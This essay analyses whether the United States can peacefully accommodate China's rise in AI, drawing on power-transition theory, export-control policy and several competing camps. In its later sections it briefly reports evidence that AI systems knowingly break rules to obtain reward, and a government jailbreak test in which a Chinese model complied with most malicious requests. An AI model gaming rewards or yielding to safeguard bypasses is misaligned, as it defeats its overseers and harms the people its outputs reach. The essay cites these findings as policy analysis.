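# Can a leading power peacefully accommodate a rising rival in AI capabilities?

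## What accommodation between powers means

In international relations, accommodation means that a leading power deliberately lets a rising one gain a larger share of influence, rights or capability, without war. Britain accommodated the United States around 1900 but went to war with Germany a few years later. Scholars have studied such pairs of states to learn whether the leading power should make concessions and whether peace follows when it does. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads the world and China is its nearest competitor. Washington could concede some of its lead to Beijing, but it is unclear whether it should or whether doing so would bring peace.

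On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power to train AI models. Three days later President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes Trump describing a dispute among American officials as he left for Asia. One side wanted "to be friendly with China" and the other "to have a blowup with China", and he called both views "acceptable". A leading power has more choices than those two, and some of them are easily confused.

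### Accommodation and its neighbours

A leading power is the state with the most power in a system, or in one field such as shipping, finance or AI. A rising power is a state whose share is growing towards the leader's, and a power transition is the period in which it approaches or overtakes the leader. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who set out power transition theory in 1958, saw this as the dangerous period. Organski argued that a large gap in power keeps the peace, because the weak cannot win and the strong have no need to fight. When the two sides are nearly equal, a challenger that dislikes the existing order is tempted to fight. A leader can accommodate the challenger by making that order worth having, which gives it less reason to fight.

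The fullest definition comes from T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University. In *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*, he describes established and rising powers adapting to and accepting each other, and dropping most or all of their hostility. The rising power gets the standing of a great power, seats in important institutions and, often, a sphere of influence, meaning a region where others defer to it. It must also be content with what it gets. A generous concession does not count if the rising power still wants more, and neither does peace between unequal states in which nobody's standing has changed.

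Accommodation comes in degrees. Paul treats Britain's acceptance of the United States as full accommodation and the Cold War as a partial case. Washington accepted the Soviet Union as a member of the postwar institutions, and each superpower in practice left the other's sphere of influence alone, but neither opened its economy to the other. American recognition of China in the 1970s was also partial. Since 2005 India has received what Paul calls symbolic accommodation, which may or may not lead to something more substantial.

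Accommodation does not require friendship. Rapprochement, the move of two hostile states to cordial relations, may accompany it, but Washington and Moscow respected each other's spheres of influence for decades without it. Leaders can also be cordial without their states accommodating each other. Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly in Shenzhen, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

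Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sketch a "core geopolitical bargain" that shows what accommodation between the two countries might look like. The United States accepts China's continued growth but still works against Chinese dominance of East Asia. China shows that it can live without global preeminence and does not step up efforts to take Taiwan by force. Even in this fairly hopeful scenario, they consider some separation of the two countries' technology unavoidable. Washington could therefore accommodate China in general and still refuse it the best chips.

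It is less clear whether accommodation has a natural stopping point. In *Global Peaceful Change and Accommodation of Rising Powers* (2018), Paul warns against confusing accommodation with replacement, since making room for China is very different from China taking America's place. But Paul's earlier chapter allows that accommodation may include replacement in the long run, and the 2018 paper describes it as a continuous process whose outcome is uncertain if Chinese demands outgrow what Washington will accept. Opponents of accommodation worry about this possibility.

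A bargain between two large countries may also harm third countries. In 1935, Paul recalls, Britain and France were ready to give Mussolini a third of Ethiopia for an alliance against Hitler, until a French newspaper printed the plan and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, had to resign. A US-China bargain today could harm the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei, whose claims in the South China Sea overlap with China's. AI policy affects third countries too. The November rule requires a US licence for shipments of the covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in Chinese hands.

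Four other policies sit close enough to accommodation to cause trouble.

Retrenchment means cutting commitments, spending or ambitions to match reduced relative power. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, in the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, find that retrenching states shift burdens to allies, hold down military budgets and stay out of disputes. Britain retrenched in 1968, when Harold Wilson's government announced that its forces would leave Singapore, Malaysia and the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971. Retrenchment may include concessions to a rival, but Britain's withdrawal was a response to its own limited means.

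Under containment, a state tries to stop a rival from expanding, and waits. The American diplomat George Kennan named the policy in 1947 in the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calling for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of the Soviet Union. The United States followed this policy, with variations, for four decades. Paul's account of the Cold War implies that a state can contain a rival in one respect and accommodate it in another.

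Appeasement is the hardest concept to separate from accommodation, partly because the word has changed its meaning. Treisman (2004) quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's neutral definition, settling quarrels by "admitting and satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise", which is nearly the same as accommodation. The word got its bad reputation in the 1930s. At Munich in September 1938 Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, and within six months German troops were in Prague. For T.V. Paul, concession usually turns into appeasement when the claimant does not stop at the expected limit. That makes sense in hindsight but is not much help to a government, which has to decide whether to concede before it knows if the claimant will stop.

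Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, define appeasement in a way that a government could apply at the time, as a series of lopsided concessions meant to avoid war, at least for now. A state may appease to remove a grievance, to concentrate on a worse enemy, or to gain time. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected war anyway and wanted time to rearm, contrary to the traditional picture of naive ministers. If they are right, Munich is weak evidence about accommodation, because Britain did not expect concessions to satisfy Germany. Critics who cite Munich against concessions to China therefore depend on the traditional reading.

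The violent alternative to accommodation is preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Sparta went to war with Athens in 431 BC, and Thucydides wrote that the real cause was Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

### Four layers of AI capability

Conceding ground "in AI" is ambiguous because the phrase covers at least four things, and a country can be strong in one and middling in another.

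Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day. The current debate about them is over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the central uncertainty: fully automating this process might give the front-runner a decisive lead, or the effects might arrive gradually. The strong form of such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could get its way against all rivals and keep that position.

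Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.

Adoption is the spread of AI through factories, offices and public services, and the two governments may measure it differently. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts the American AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", with China's AI+ framework, which describes AI as an engine of economic development. Werbach reads the Chinese approach as treating AI as a means rather than an end. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wants as much of the world's AI use as possible to run on American models and hardware, so by that measure a Chinese factory running American AI is an American success.

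Military use is the layer that bears most directly on war and the one outsiders see least. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss automated decisions that leave less time to think in a crisis, cyberattacks on command systems, and the possibility that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undo its nuclear deterrent. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that even superintelligent AI would struggle against countermeasures.

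These layers affect one another but can move in different directions. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who expect tighter American controls to constrain access to computing power, but also expect demand for cheap AI services to speed the switch to Chinese chips. The newspaper has an interest in the optimistic part of that forecast, but it is plausible that one American measure could both hold back Chinese frontier models and help Chinese chipmakers.

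Most of the open haggling between Washington and Beijing concerns chips, because they are physical objects and a handful of firms make the best ones. A government can stop a shipment, allow it, or allow a worse version, using export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Nothing similar works for the other layers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and the publisher cannot take it back. Adoption depends on the decisions of millions of firms. Governments hide their military uses of AI, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles.

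So Washington can bargain with access to chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Ten months later the department was closing off rented access to chips abroad. Beijing can also offer concessions. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Beijing extended a pause on its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, and held back retaliation over the new chip rule while it watched how Washington would enforce it.

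Whether chip sales count as accommodation, however, depends on their purpose. Rhodium Group describes a camp around Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, that favours sales because they would keep China dependent on American compute. That is a plan for staying ahead, whereas someone who favours the same sales because China has a fair claim to a bigger share is proposing accommodation. The sales would look the same under either policy, so Beijing might not be able to tell which one it faces.

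### Who is declining?

Discussions of accommodation usually assume that everyone knows which state is declining. MacDonald and Parent could assume this because they had a single measure. They count a great power as being in acute relative decline when it drops a place in the ranking by share of world economic output and stays there for five years or more. AI has no such agreed measure. The United States could lose share in AI adoption and chip manufacturing while extending its lead in frontier models.

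Even within one layer, the balance could shift either way. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, American compute in 2030 is three to seventeen times what Chinese firms can use, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how well Chinese chip production goes. Unlike Britain, which had little influence over how fast American industry grew in the 1890s, Washington has some influence over how fast Chinese compute grows, so if China falls behind, Beijing can blame the United States for the decline.

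Either side may therefore fear that its position will worsen. American advocates of tight controls say the United States has limited time to use its compute lead before China catches up. A planner in Beijing can look at the same facts and conclude that the United States is about to pull away for good. Whoever expects to be weaker later has a motive for preventive war, and here that could be the leader, the challenger or, if each believes its own worst forecast, both. An expected shift in power also makes bargains harder to sustain, since a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail when one of them will later have reason to break it, which theorists call a commitment problem.

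People in Washington and elsewhere give three competing answers to whether a leading power can peacefully accommodate a rising rival in AI. Some want the United States to widen its lead, trusting strength to keep the peace. Others would make room for China because they think a rival with a stake in the international order is safer than one shut out of it. A newer school relies on mutual deterrence. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would discourage the other's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The three camps disagree about whether Britain's experience with the United States applies to a rival with a different political system, how large and sudden a shift in power AI could bring, and what lessons to draw from the bargaining over chips. They disagree most sharply about restraint, a state's choice not to build or use a capability that would threaten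 a rival's survival, and about whether any government could believe another's promise of restraint.

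## The case for keeping the American lead

People who want the United States to keep its lead in AI often argue that the lead will preserve peace. They think a China that had nearly caught up would be more dangerous than one well behind. Some base this view on a theory about declining states, others on a forecast about superintelligence. Many also distrust the Chinese government, or think that withholding technology lets the United States gain time while giving up little.

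### Fear of decline

Organski thought the dangerous state was the challenger that had almost drawn level. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks it is more often the state on its way down. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland points out that a rising state has little reason to attack while it is still rising, because it can get what it wants later and at less cost. A state past its peak does worse the longer it waits. On Copeland's reading, German leaders started both world wars only after they saw Germany declining, and in seven major wars before 1900 the declining power also brought on the fighting. (Graham Allison's better-known count of power transitions asks how many ended in war, which is a separate question from who started it.)

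Copeland assumes that states mainly want security and cannot be sure what others will want in future. Under those conditions, the state most likely to begin a major war is a dominant military power in decline. If there are several great powers, it will probably attack only with a large military advantage, but if there are only two, it may attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. War is more likely if its leaders expect a deep decline they cannot stop. They can expect this even when they have the best army, because a rival's economy is growing faster.

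Copeland's cases run from ancient Greece to the Cuban missile crisis, and the book is not about AI. Applied to AI, though, the theory supports an American lead without assuming anything bad about China. If American leaders came to believe that China was about to overtake the United States for good in a technology with large military uses, they, rather than China's leaders, would be tempted to do something drastic, and a secure lead removes that temptation.

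Advocates of tight controls more often say that time to act is running out. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *2028* (2026) that 2026 may turn out to have been the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. This reasoning resembles Copeland's, with export controls in place of war. The leading power acts while it is ahead because it may not be ahead later.

### What being first might be worth

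Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The best-known argument that the first country to build it would dominate the others appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, from his series *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans and working day and night. They might make a century's progress in military technology in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and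 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI speeds up research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. If AI can improve itself quickly, a few months might be enough.

Nuclear weapons normally protect a weaker state from this kind of defeat. Aschenbrenner thinks they would stop doing so, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. This is the most extreme form of decisive strategic advantage and the part of the argument with the least evidence. Fearon's argument about countermeasures applies here. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal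 advantage on a frontier model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Even *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that wants a bigger American lead, concedes that America's nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union did not last long.

Aschenbrenner did not think the American lead was safe either. In a decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. It could also steal the algorithms, because security at American labs was poor and a spy could pass on the key ideas behind a frontier model in an hour's phone call. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to treat AI as a national security project and lock down the labs. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check on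 these forecasts, finds them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. For instance, the government loosened export controls, which was not the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

Five months after the essay, the idea of a race to superhuman AI had official backing. All 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's key recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that at least matches humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, Congress would give AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project a "DX" rating, which puts its orders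 ahead of other defence work.

The commission has since put more weight on keeping technology from China. In its *2025 Recommendations* (2025), it asked Congress to consider merging the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. It still wanted to win the race, and wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". The commission says that China's military is trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that export controls are keeping it behind (Stan, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026).

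### Why it matters that the rival is China

The arguments so far would apply to any rival, democratic or not. Most supporters of the lead also think China's system of government makes concessions more dangerous.

One reason to keep the American lead is that few people can restrain China's leader. In 2024 the commission wrote that the Chinese system demands such complete loyalty to Xi that probably nobody could talk him out of a step that risked a catastrophic war. If that is right, making a concession to China means trusting one man's judgement, and his successor could be just as unconstrained.

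Another argument for keeping the lead is that AI may make dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argue that powerful AI could do the enforcers' work and remove that check. Aschenbrenner's concern is not just that American values are better. He does not claim to know what the right values are, and for that reason wants societies that can find and correct their mistakes. Supporters of accommodation can normally hope that a rival will mellow with time and trade. But if AI protects the Communist Party from China's population, an American concession on AI could remove one of the main ways China might change.

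CNAS instead bases its case on the poor prospects for cooperation. It rates the potential for US-China cooperation in four areas where AI raises large moral and safety questions: low on the conduct of war and genetic engineering, negligible on state power, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. It fears that two equal powers that cannot agree on rules will lower each other's standards, so it considers even near-equal capabilities hazardous. CNAS therefore wants the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority" while continuing to talk to Beijing about subjects such as AI in nuclear command. It acknowledges that safety advocates fear a race but replies that the race has already begun.

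Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used a common method of bypassing a model's safeguards. A 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. Anthropic competes with these labs, but the government ran the test and the gap is large. These figures are evidence about Chinese companies, however, and much weaker evidence about whether the Chinese government would keep an agreement, which accommodation would depend on.

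### Denial as the cheaper option

A leading power can try to stay ahead by outspending its rival, denying it technology or attacking it. Denial loses the United States some sales and goodwill, which is very little compared with the harm of a war. It also looks feasible, because China cannot yet make enough advanced chips for itself. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models by 2028.

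Anthropic argues that China stays close to the frontier by getting round the controls. Smugglers bring in servers, and American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth. Chinese labs also rent computing power abroad, which the November rule targets. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case through thousands of fake accounts. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company was still pressing for tighter controls in July, arguing that distillation was closing the gap.

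The United States could use the time its lead provides to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly building better AI, to check that its systems were under control, but that a country two months ahead would not dare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls on AI companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up, without giving up the American lead. His plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. Meanwhile, he wants Washington to block sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them. According to Rhodium Group, the United States can slow down only if China does too, and Amodei sees export controls partly as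 a way to make an American slowdown possible.

The other half of the argument is that Washington cannot take back a concession on capability. It can raise a tariff again, but it cannot delete every copy of a model or make Chinese engineers forget what they learned from training it. In November the chairmen behind a joint report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) drew a parallel with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. The chairmen fear the same will happen with Chinese open-weight models, which American firms already use widely. This example concerns American dependence on China rather than an American concession to it, but it shows how much harder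 it is to remove a technology than to adopt it.

The argument applies less well to chips than to models, because chips go out of date in a few years and an American cloud company can cut off a customer who only rents them. Rhodium Group's projections put the American compute lead in 2027 at twelve to one under strict enforcement, against seven to one if Chinese firms rent through the big American cloud companies. If Chinese chipmaking goes well, the lead in 2030 would be five to one under strict enforcement and three to one with renting, the low end of Rhodium's range. Most of the gain from strict enforcement therefore comes early, which fits the claim that denial buys time but gives little support to hopes of a permanent lead.

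Some people inside the commission have doubts too. *Two Loops*, a staff paper from March 2026, argues that open models need less compute to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can use them widely and collect industrial data that nobody else has. It warns that even successful controls on training compute may not stop China from building an advantage this way.

### Withhold the chips or sell them?

Supporters of the lead disagree most about whether to sell China chips. Anthropic and the congressional hawks oppose sales, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants to sell chips to keep China dependent and thinks tighter controls would only speed up Chinese chipmaking. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If that executive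 is right, sales will not create the dependence Huang hopes for. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese labs and Anthropic competes with them.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thinks that any delay in tightening controls could hand China the lead. According to Rhodium Group, Huang sees self-improvement as another step in normal development, which would make revenue and customers matter more. Anthropic's view is somewhere between Huang's and Aschenbrenner's. It expects powerful AI soon but objects to the word "race" because it sees no point at which one side will have won for good.

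The Trump administration contains both camps. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record, but his Commerce Department eased the rules on Nvidia's H200 chip in January. The tougher November rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Rhodium Group calls it a coup by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Huang's resignation looked like a defeat for the sellers until Trump intervened to have him reinstated (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

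Congressional hawks lean towards denying China chips. In November the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", quoted in ChinaTechNews's *US Congressional Committee accuses China* (2026). If so, China will buy American chips only until it can do without them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called in August for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The statement doesn't specify which measures, and both Huang and Amodei could probably endorse it.

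### China can fear decline too

The strongest objection to this case is that an open bid for a permanent lead gives Beijing the same fear of decline. China is the weaker power, but Copeland allows that in a world of two great powers even the weaker one may attack. Aschenbrenner addresses the problem in a footnote, writing that there will be a limited period before one side has irreversibly pulled ahead, during which the others will have "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters".

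So far Beijing has responded with words, but they suggest how it reads American intentions. Amodei urged a slowdown in his September essay, which Beijing called a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, much as nuclear powers helped countries without nuclear weapons to develop nuclear energy. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. The United States would give up little by keeping the deal, which counts in its favour. But the offer would come just as Chinese leaders realised they were going to lose, when they would have most reason to strike. They would also have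 to trust a country that would soon be strong enough to ignore its promise. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty between equals because either side could too easily break it.

Anthropic makes a milder case. It says it wants a "safe, near-term lead" and hopes for peaceful relations. It thinks Beijing will be more willing to discuss safety when the United States is well ahead, and it expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. But in the future it hopes for, the lead keeps growing and reinforces itself, so Beijing could reasonably conclude that the lead is meant to be permanent.

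The most convincing reply, which does not depend on Chinese trust, is that near-equality would be frightening too. Aschenbrenner and CNAS both argue that each government would rush ahead for fear that the other would get there first, and that new weapons would repeatedly upset deterrence. If so, Washington would have to choose between a lead that gives its rival a motive to strike and a race that gives both sides one. How bad either would be depends on how fast AI shifts the balance of power. If the shift is gradual, Chinese leaders will never face a last chance to act and the objection is much weaker, but a lead of a year or two will also be worth far less than Aschenbrenner supposes.

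## The case for making room for China

People who would make room for China think Washington can avoid both a lead that frightens Beijing and a race that frightens both countries. In its strongest form, their argument is that the United States can slow China's rise but not stop it, and that neither country could win a war against the other. Neither is likely to start one unless its leaders feel cornered, so Washington should concede what it would lose anyway and defend only what it cannot do without. They also argue that an AI race might produce systems nobody controls, which would hurt Americans more than a stronger China would.

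Hardly anyone defends the whole case for making room for China. International relations scholars make the argument about war, AI safety writers make the argument about control, and the two groups want different things from Washington.

### Why the transition might stay peaceful

T. V. Paul, Kai He and two other political scientists set out the hopeful view in *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026). They think the United States will go on declining relative to China and that Trump's trade policies may speed this up, but they expect the transition of power to be more peaceful than earlier ones.

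Their main reason is military. Before 1914 European leaders wrongly believed that new weapons favoured whoever struck first, and this mistake helped start the First World War. Today any attacker would face nuclear retaliation, and in their view conventional technology also favours defence. Great powers therefore compete through tariffs, export controls and influence in international institutions, and their rivalry looks more like a contest for advantage than a fight for survival.

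They also agree with the theorist Kenneth Waltz that a world of two great powers is fairly stable, because each balances the other. Organski, by contrast, thought the danger came from near-equality, and it is hard to say whether the two countries have reached it. In 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces and China $314 billion. The American economy produced 26.5% of world output and China's 16.6%, but adjusted for prices, China's economy has been the larger since 2017.

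In this account, smaller states also help keep the peace. Most hedge between the two powers and avoid military alliances with either, and few gave in to Trump's tariffs. A great power that cannot gather a bloc behind it will find a world war harder to fight, and it has to offer other countries something to win their support.

The last part of the argument is that advanced technologies spread quickly. He and colleagues concede that a "foolproof offensive capability" in the hands of one power could change everything, but they think this spread makes it unlikely in the near term. Aschenbrenner forecasts exactly that capability, so their argument assumes his forecast is wrong. The evidence on AI is mixed. Chinese labs can learn from American models and publish their own, but computing power spreads much more slowly, as Rhodium Group's projections suggest. If AI spreads quickly, Washington gives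 up little by making room for China, since it would lose its lead anyway. If AI spreads slowly, Washington gives up more, and the fear that the concession is meant to calm is also better founded.

Taiwan is the other weak point. He and his colleagues do not rule out large-scale war there, but they expect deterrence to keep it from becoming a full war for dominance between the two powers. That expectation depends heavily on restraint during battle.

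The Carnegie project on coexistence in the 2030s bases its case on rough equality between the United States and China. Chivvis and colleagues cite forecasts that China's growth will slow from 5% in 2024 to a little over 3% in 2029. At that pace its economy would probably pass America's by 2050, but be only about 15% larger. China is easier to live with if it cannot dominate the world economy. In East Asia, the Carnegie researchers want a military balance, with more American submarines, bombers and long-range missiles. They also see some good in China's plan for 1,500 nuclear warheads by 2035, because China would have more reason to negotiate limits if it were sure it could retaliate.

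Chivvis and colleagues take as their model détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. Détente came after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons and the dividing line in Europe had stopped moving. East Asia has no such settled line. On Taiwan, they admit, Washington defines the status quo by territory and Beijing defines it by politics, so each can believe the other is changing it.

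They offer China less on technology than one might expect. They would keep existing export controls and hope Beijing comes to see such limits as normal, since the United States withholds its best technology even from close allies. But they think controls can only delay China, and that each new one will delay it less as Chinese research improves. They expected Washington to add restrictions more slowly over the following decade, but it was still adding them two years later.

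### What a race would risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the argument to AI. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of AI.

Being overtaken is the simplest of these. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Aschenbrenner worried about this too.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up military AI and might tempt the weaker side to automate the launch of nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Secret cyberattacks could compromise a government's systems without its knowledge, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power just for running data centres, partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United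 States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments slower to guard against AI that escapes control.

That last danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Training rewards a system's behavior but reveals little about the reasons for it. Rendall and colleagues report evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing, among other things, the evaluator METR's investigation of the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. Racing would leave less time for safety work,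 and if several countries can each take a reckless step, the least cautious country determines the risk for everyone.

Aschenbrenner concluded the opposite, that a country with a healthy lead has room to slow down. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

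Rendall and colleagues make modest recommendations. They want Chinese experts included in existing forums on AI safety, and they want American researchers to share methods of controlling AI even if China shares nothing in return. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want Moscow to lose control of its arsenal. The parallel is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Still, a government could follow all these recommendations without conceding any chips or territory to China, so the paper is better evidence against racing than for accommodation.

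### Is China racing?

The case depends heavily on its proponents' judgement that China is not yet determined to reach superintelligence first. American restraint would give China the lead if it is already racing, but an American race could push China into joining if it is not.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not appear to be in an AI race, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to win. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race to "US-associated actors", and note that much of the lobbying comes from the American technology industry, which has an interest in China being seen as a threat. Werbach, writing in November 2025, also found artificial general intelligence less central to the thinking of China's leading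 developers. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek were publishing their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd if the models were meant as weapons for global dominance.

But other explanations fit the same facts. A company that is behind may publish its models to win users. A country short of advanced chips will look as if it is not racing, even if its leaders want to race. A secret programme would leave no public trace, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does "in public".

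China clearly wants to lead in AI. Xi has told the country to "take the lead and win advantages". In *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn't*, the Tsinghua University researcher An (2019) described both powers as seeking a head start in a "battle for the destiny of the country", and compared the mood in China to the drive that gave it nuclear weapons and a satellite. Wanting to lead in AI is different from racing to superintelligence, but superintelligence has become harder for Beijing to ignore. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

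The judgement was reasonable on the evidence of 2025 but is shakier at the end of 2026. It would no longer hold if Beijing began to pool its scarce chips in one state project, or if Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models and the government gave no commercial reason.

### What making room would mean in AI

The smallest concession would be to accept parity in civilian models. Washington would stop trying to prevent China from matching the best American models and would treat a Chinese model that did so as ordinary competition. American companies would lose customers, and the United States would lose some influence over the technology other countries use. But a model used for civilian work, such as writing advertisements, might also be able to attack a power grid. Werbach points out that the ability to find unknown flaws in software, or to persuade people to become spies, is useful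 to both criminals and governments, and that neither country is likely to give it up.

Selling some chips goes further, because it helps China reach parity. The United States has already tried this with Nvidia's H200, clearing sales to about ten buyers by May 2026, according to Reuters reporting cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan a decent peace at the Trump Xi summit*. By then it had also eased controls on mid-range chips and equipment, while China had suspended controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The best chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines remained off limits. Anthropic and Jensen Huang disagree about how harmful such sales are.

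A bigger step would be to write the rules for AI together with China. Werbach suggests starting with shared tests for AI systems, standards for open-weight models and work on extreme risks. He also thinks the two governments might cooperate on using AI to govern, since American agencies have pushed facial recognition and the pooling of federal data, and China already uses such tools widely. They could then resist other countries' attempts to limit these uses. European governments, whose AI law bans social scoring, and the people under surveillance would have reason to object to this cooperation.

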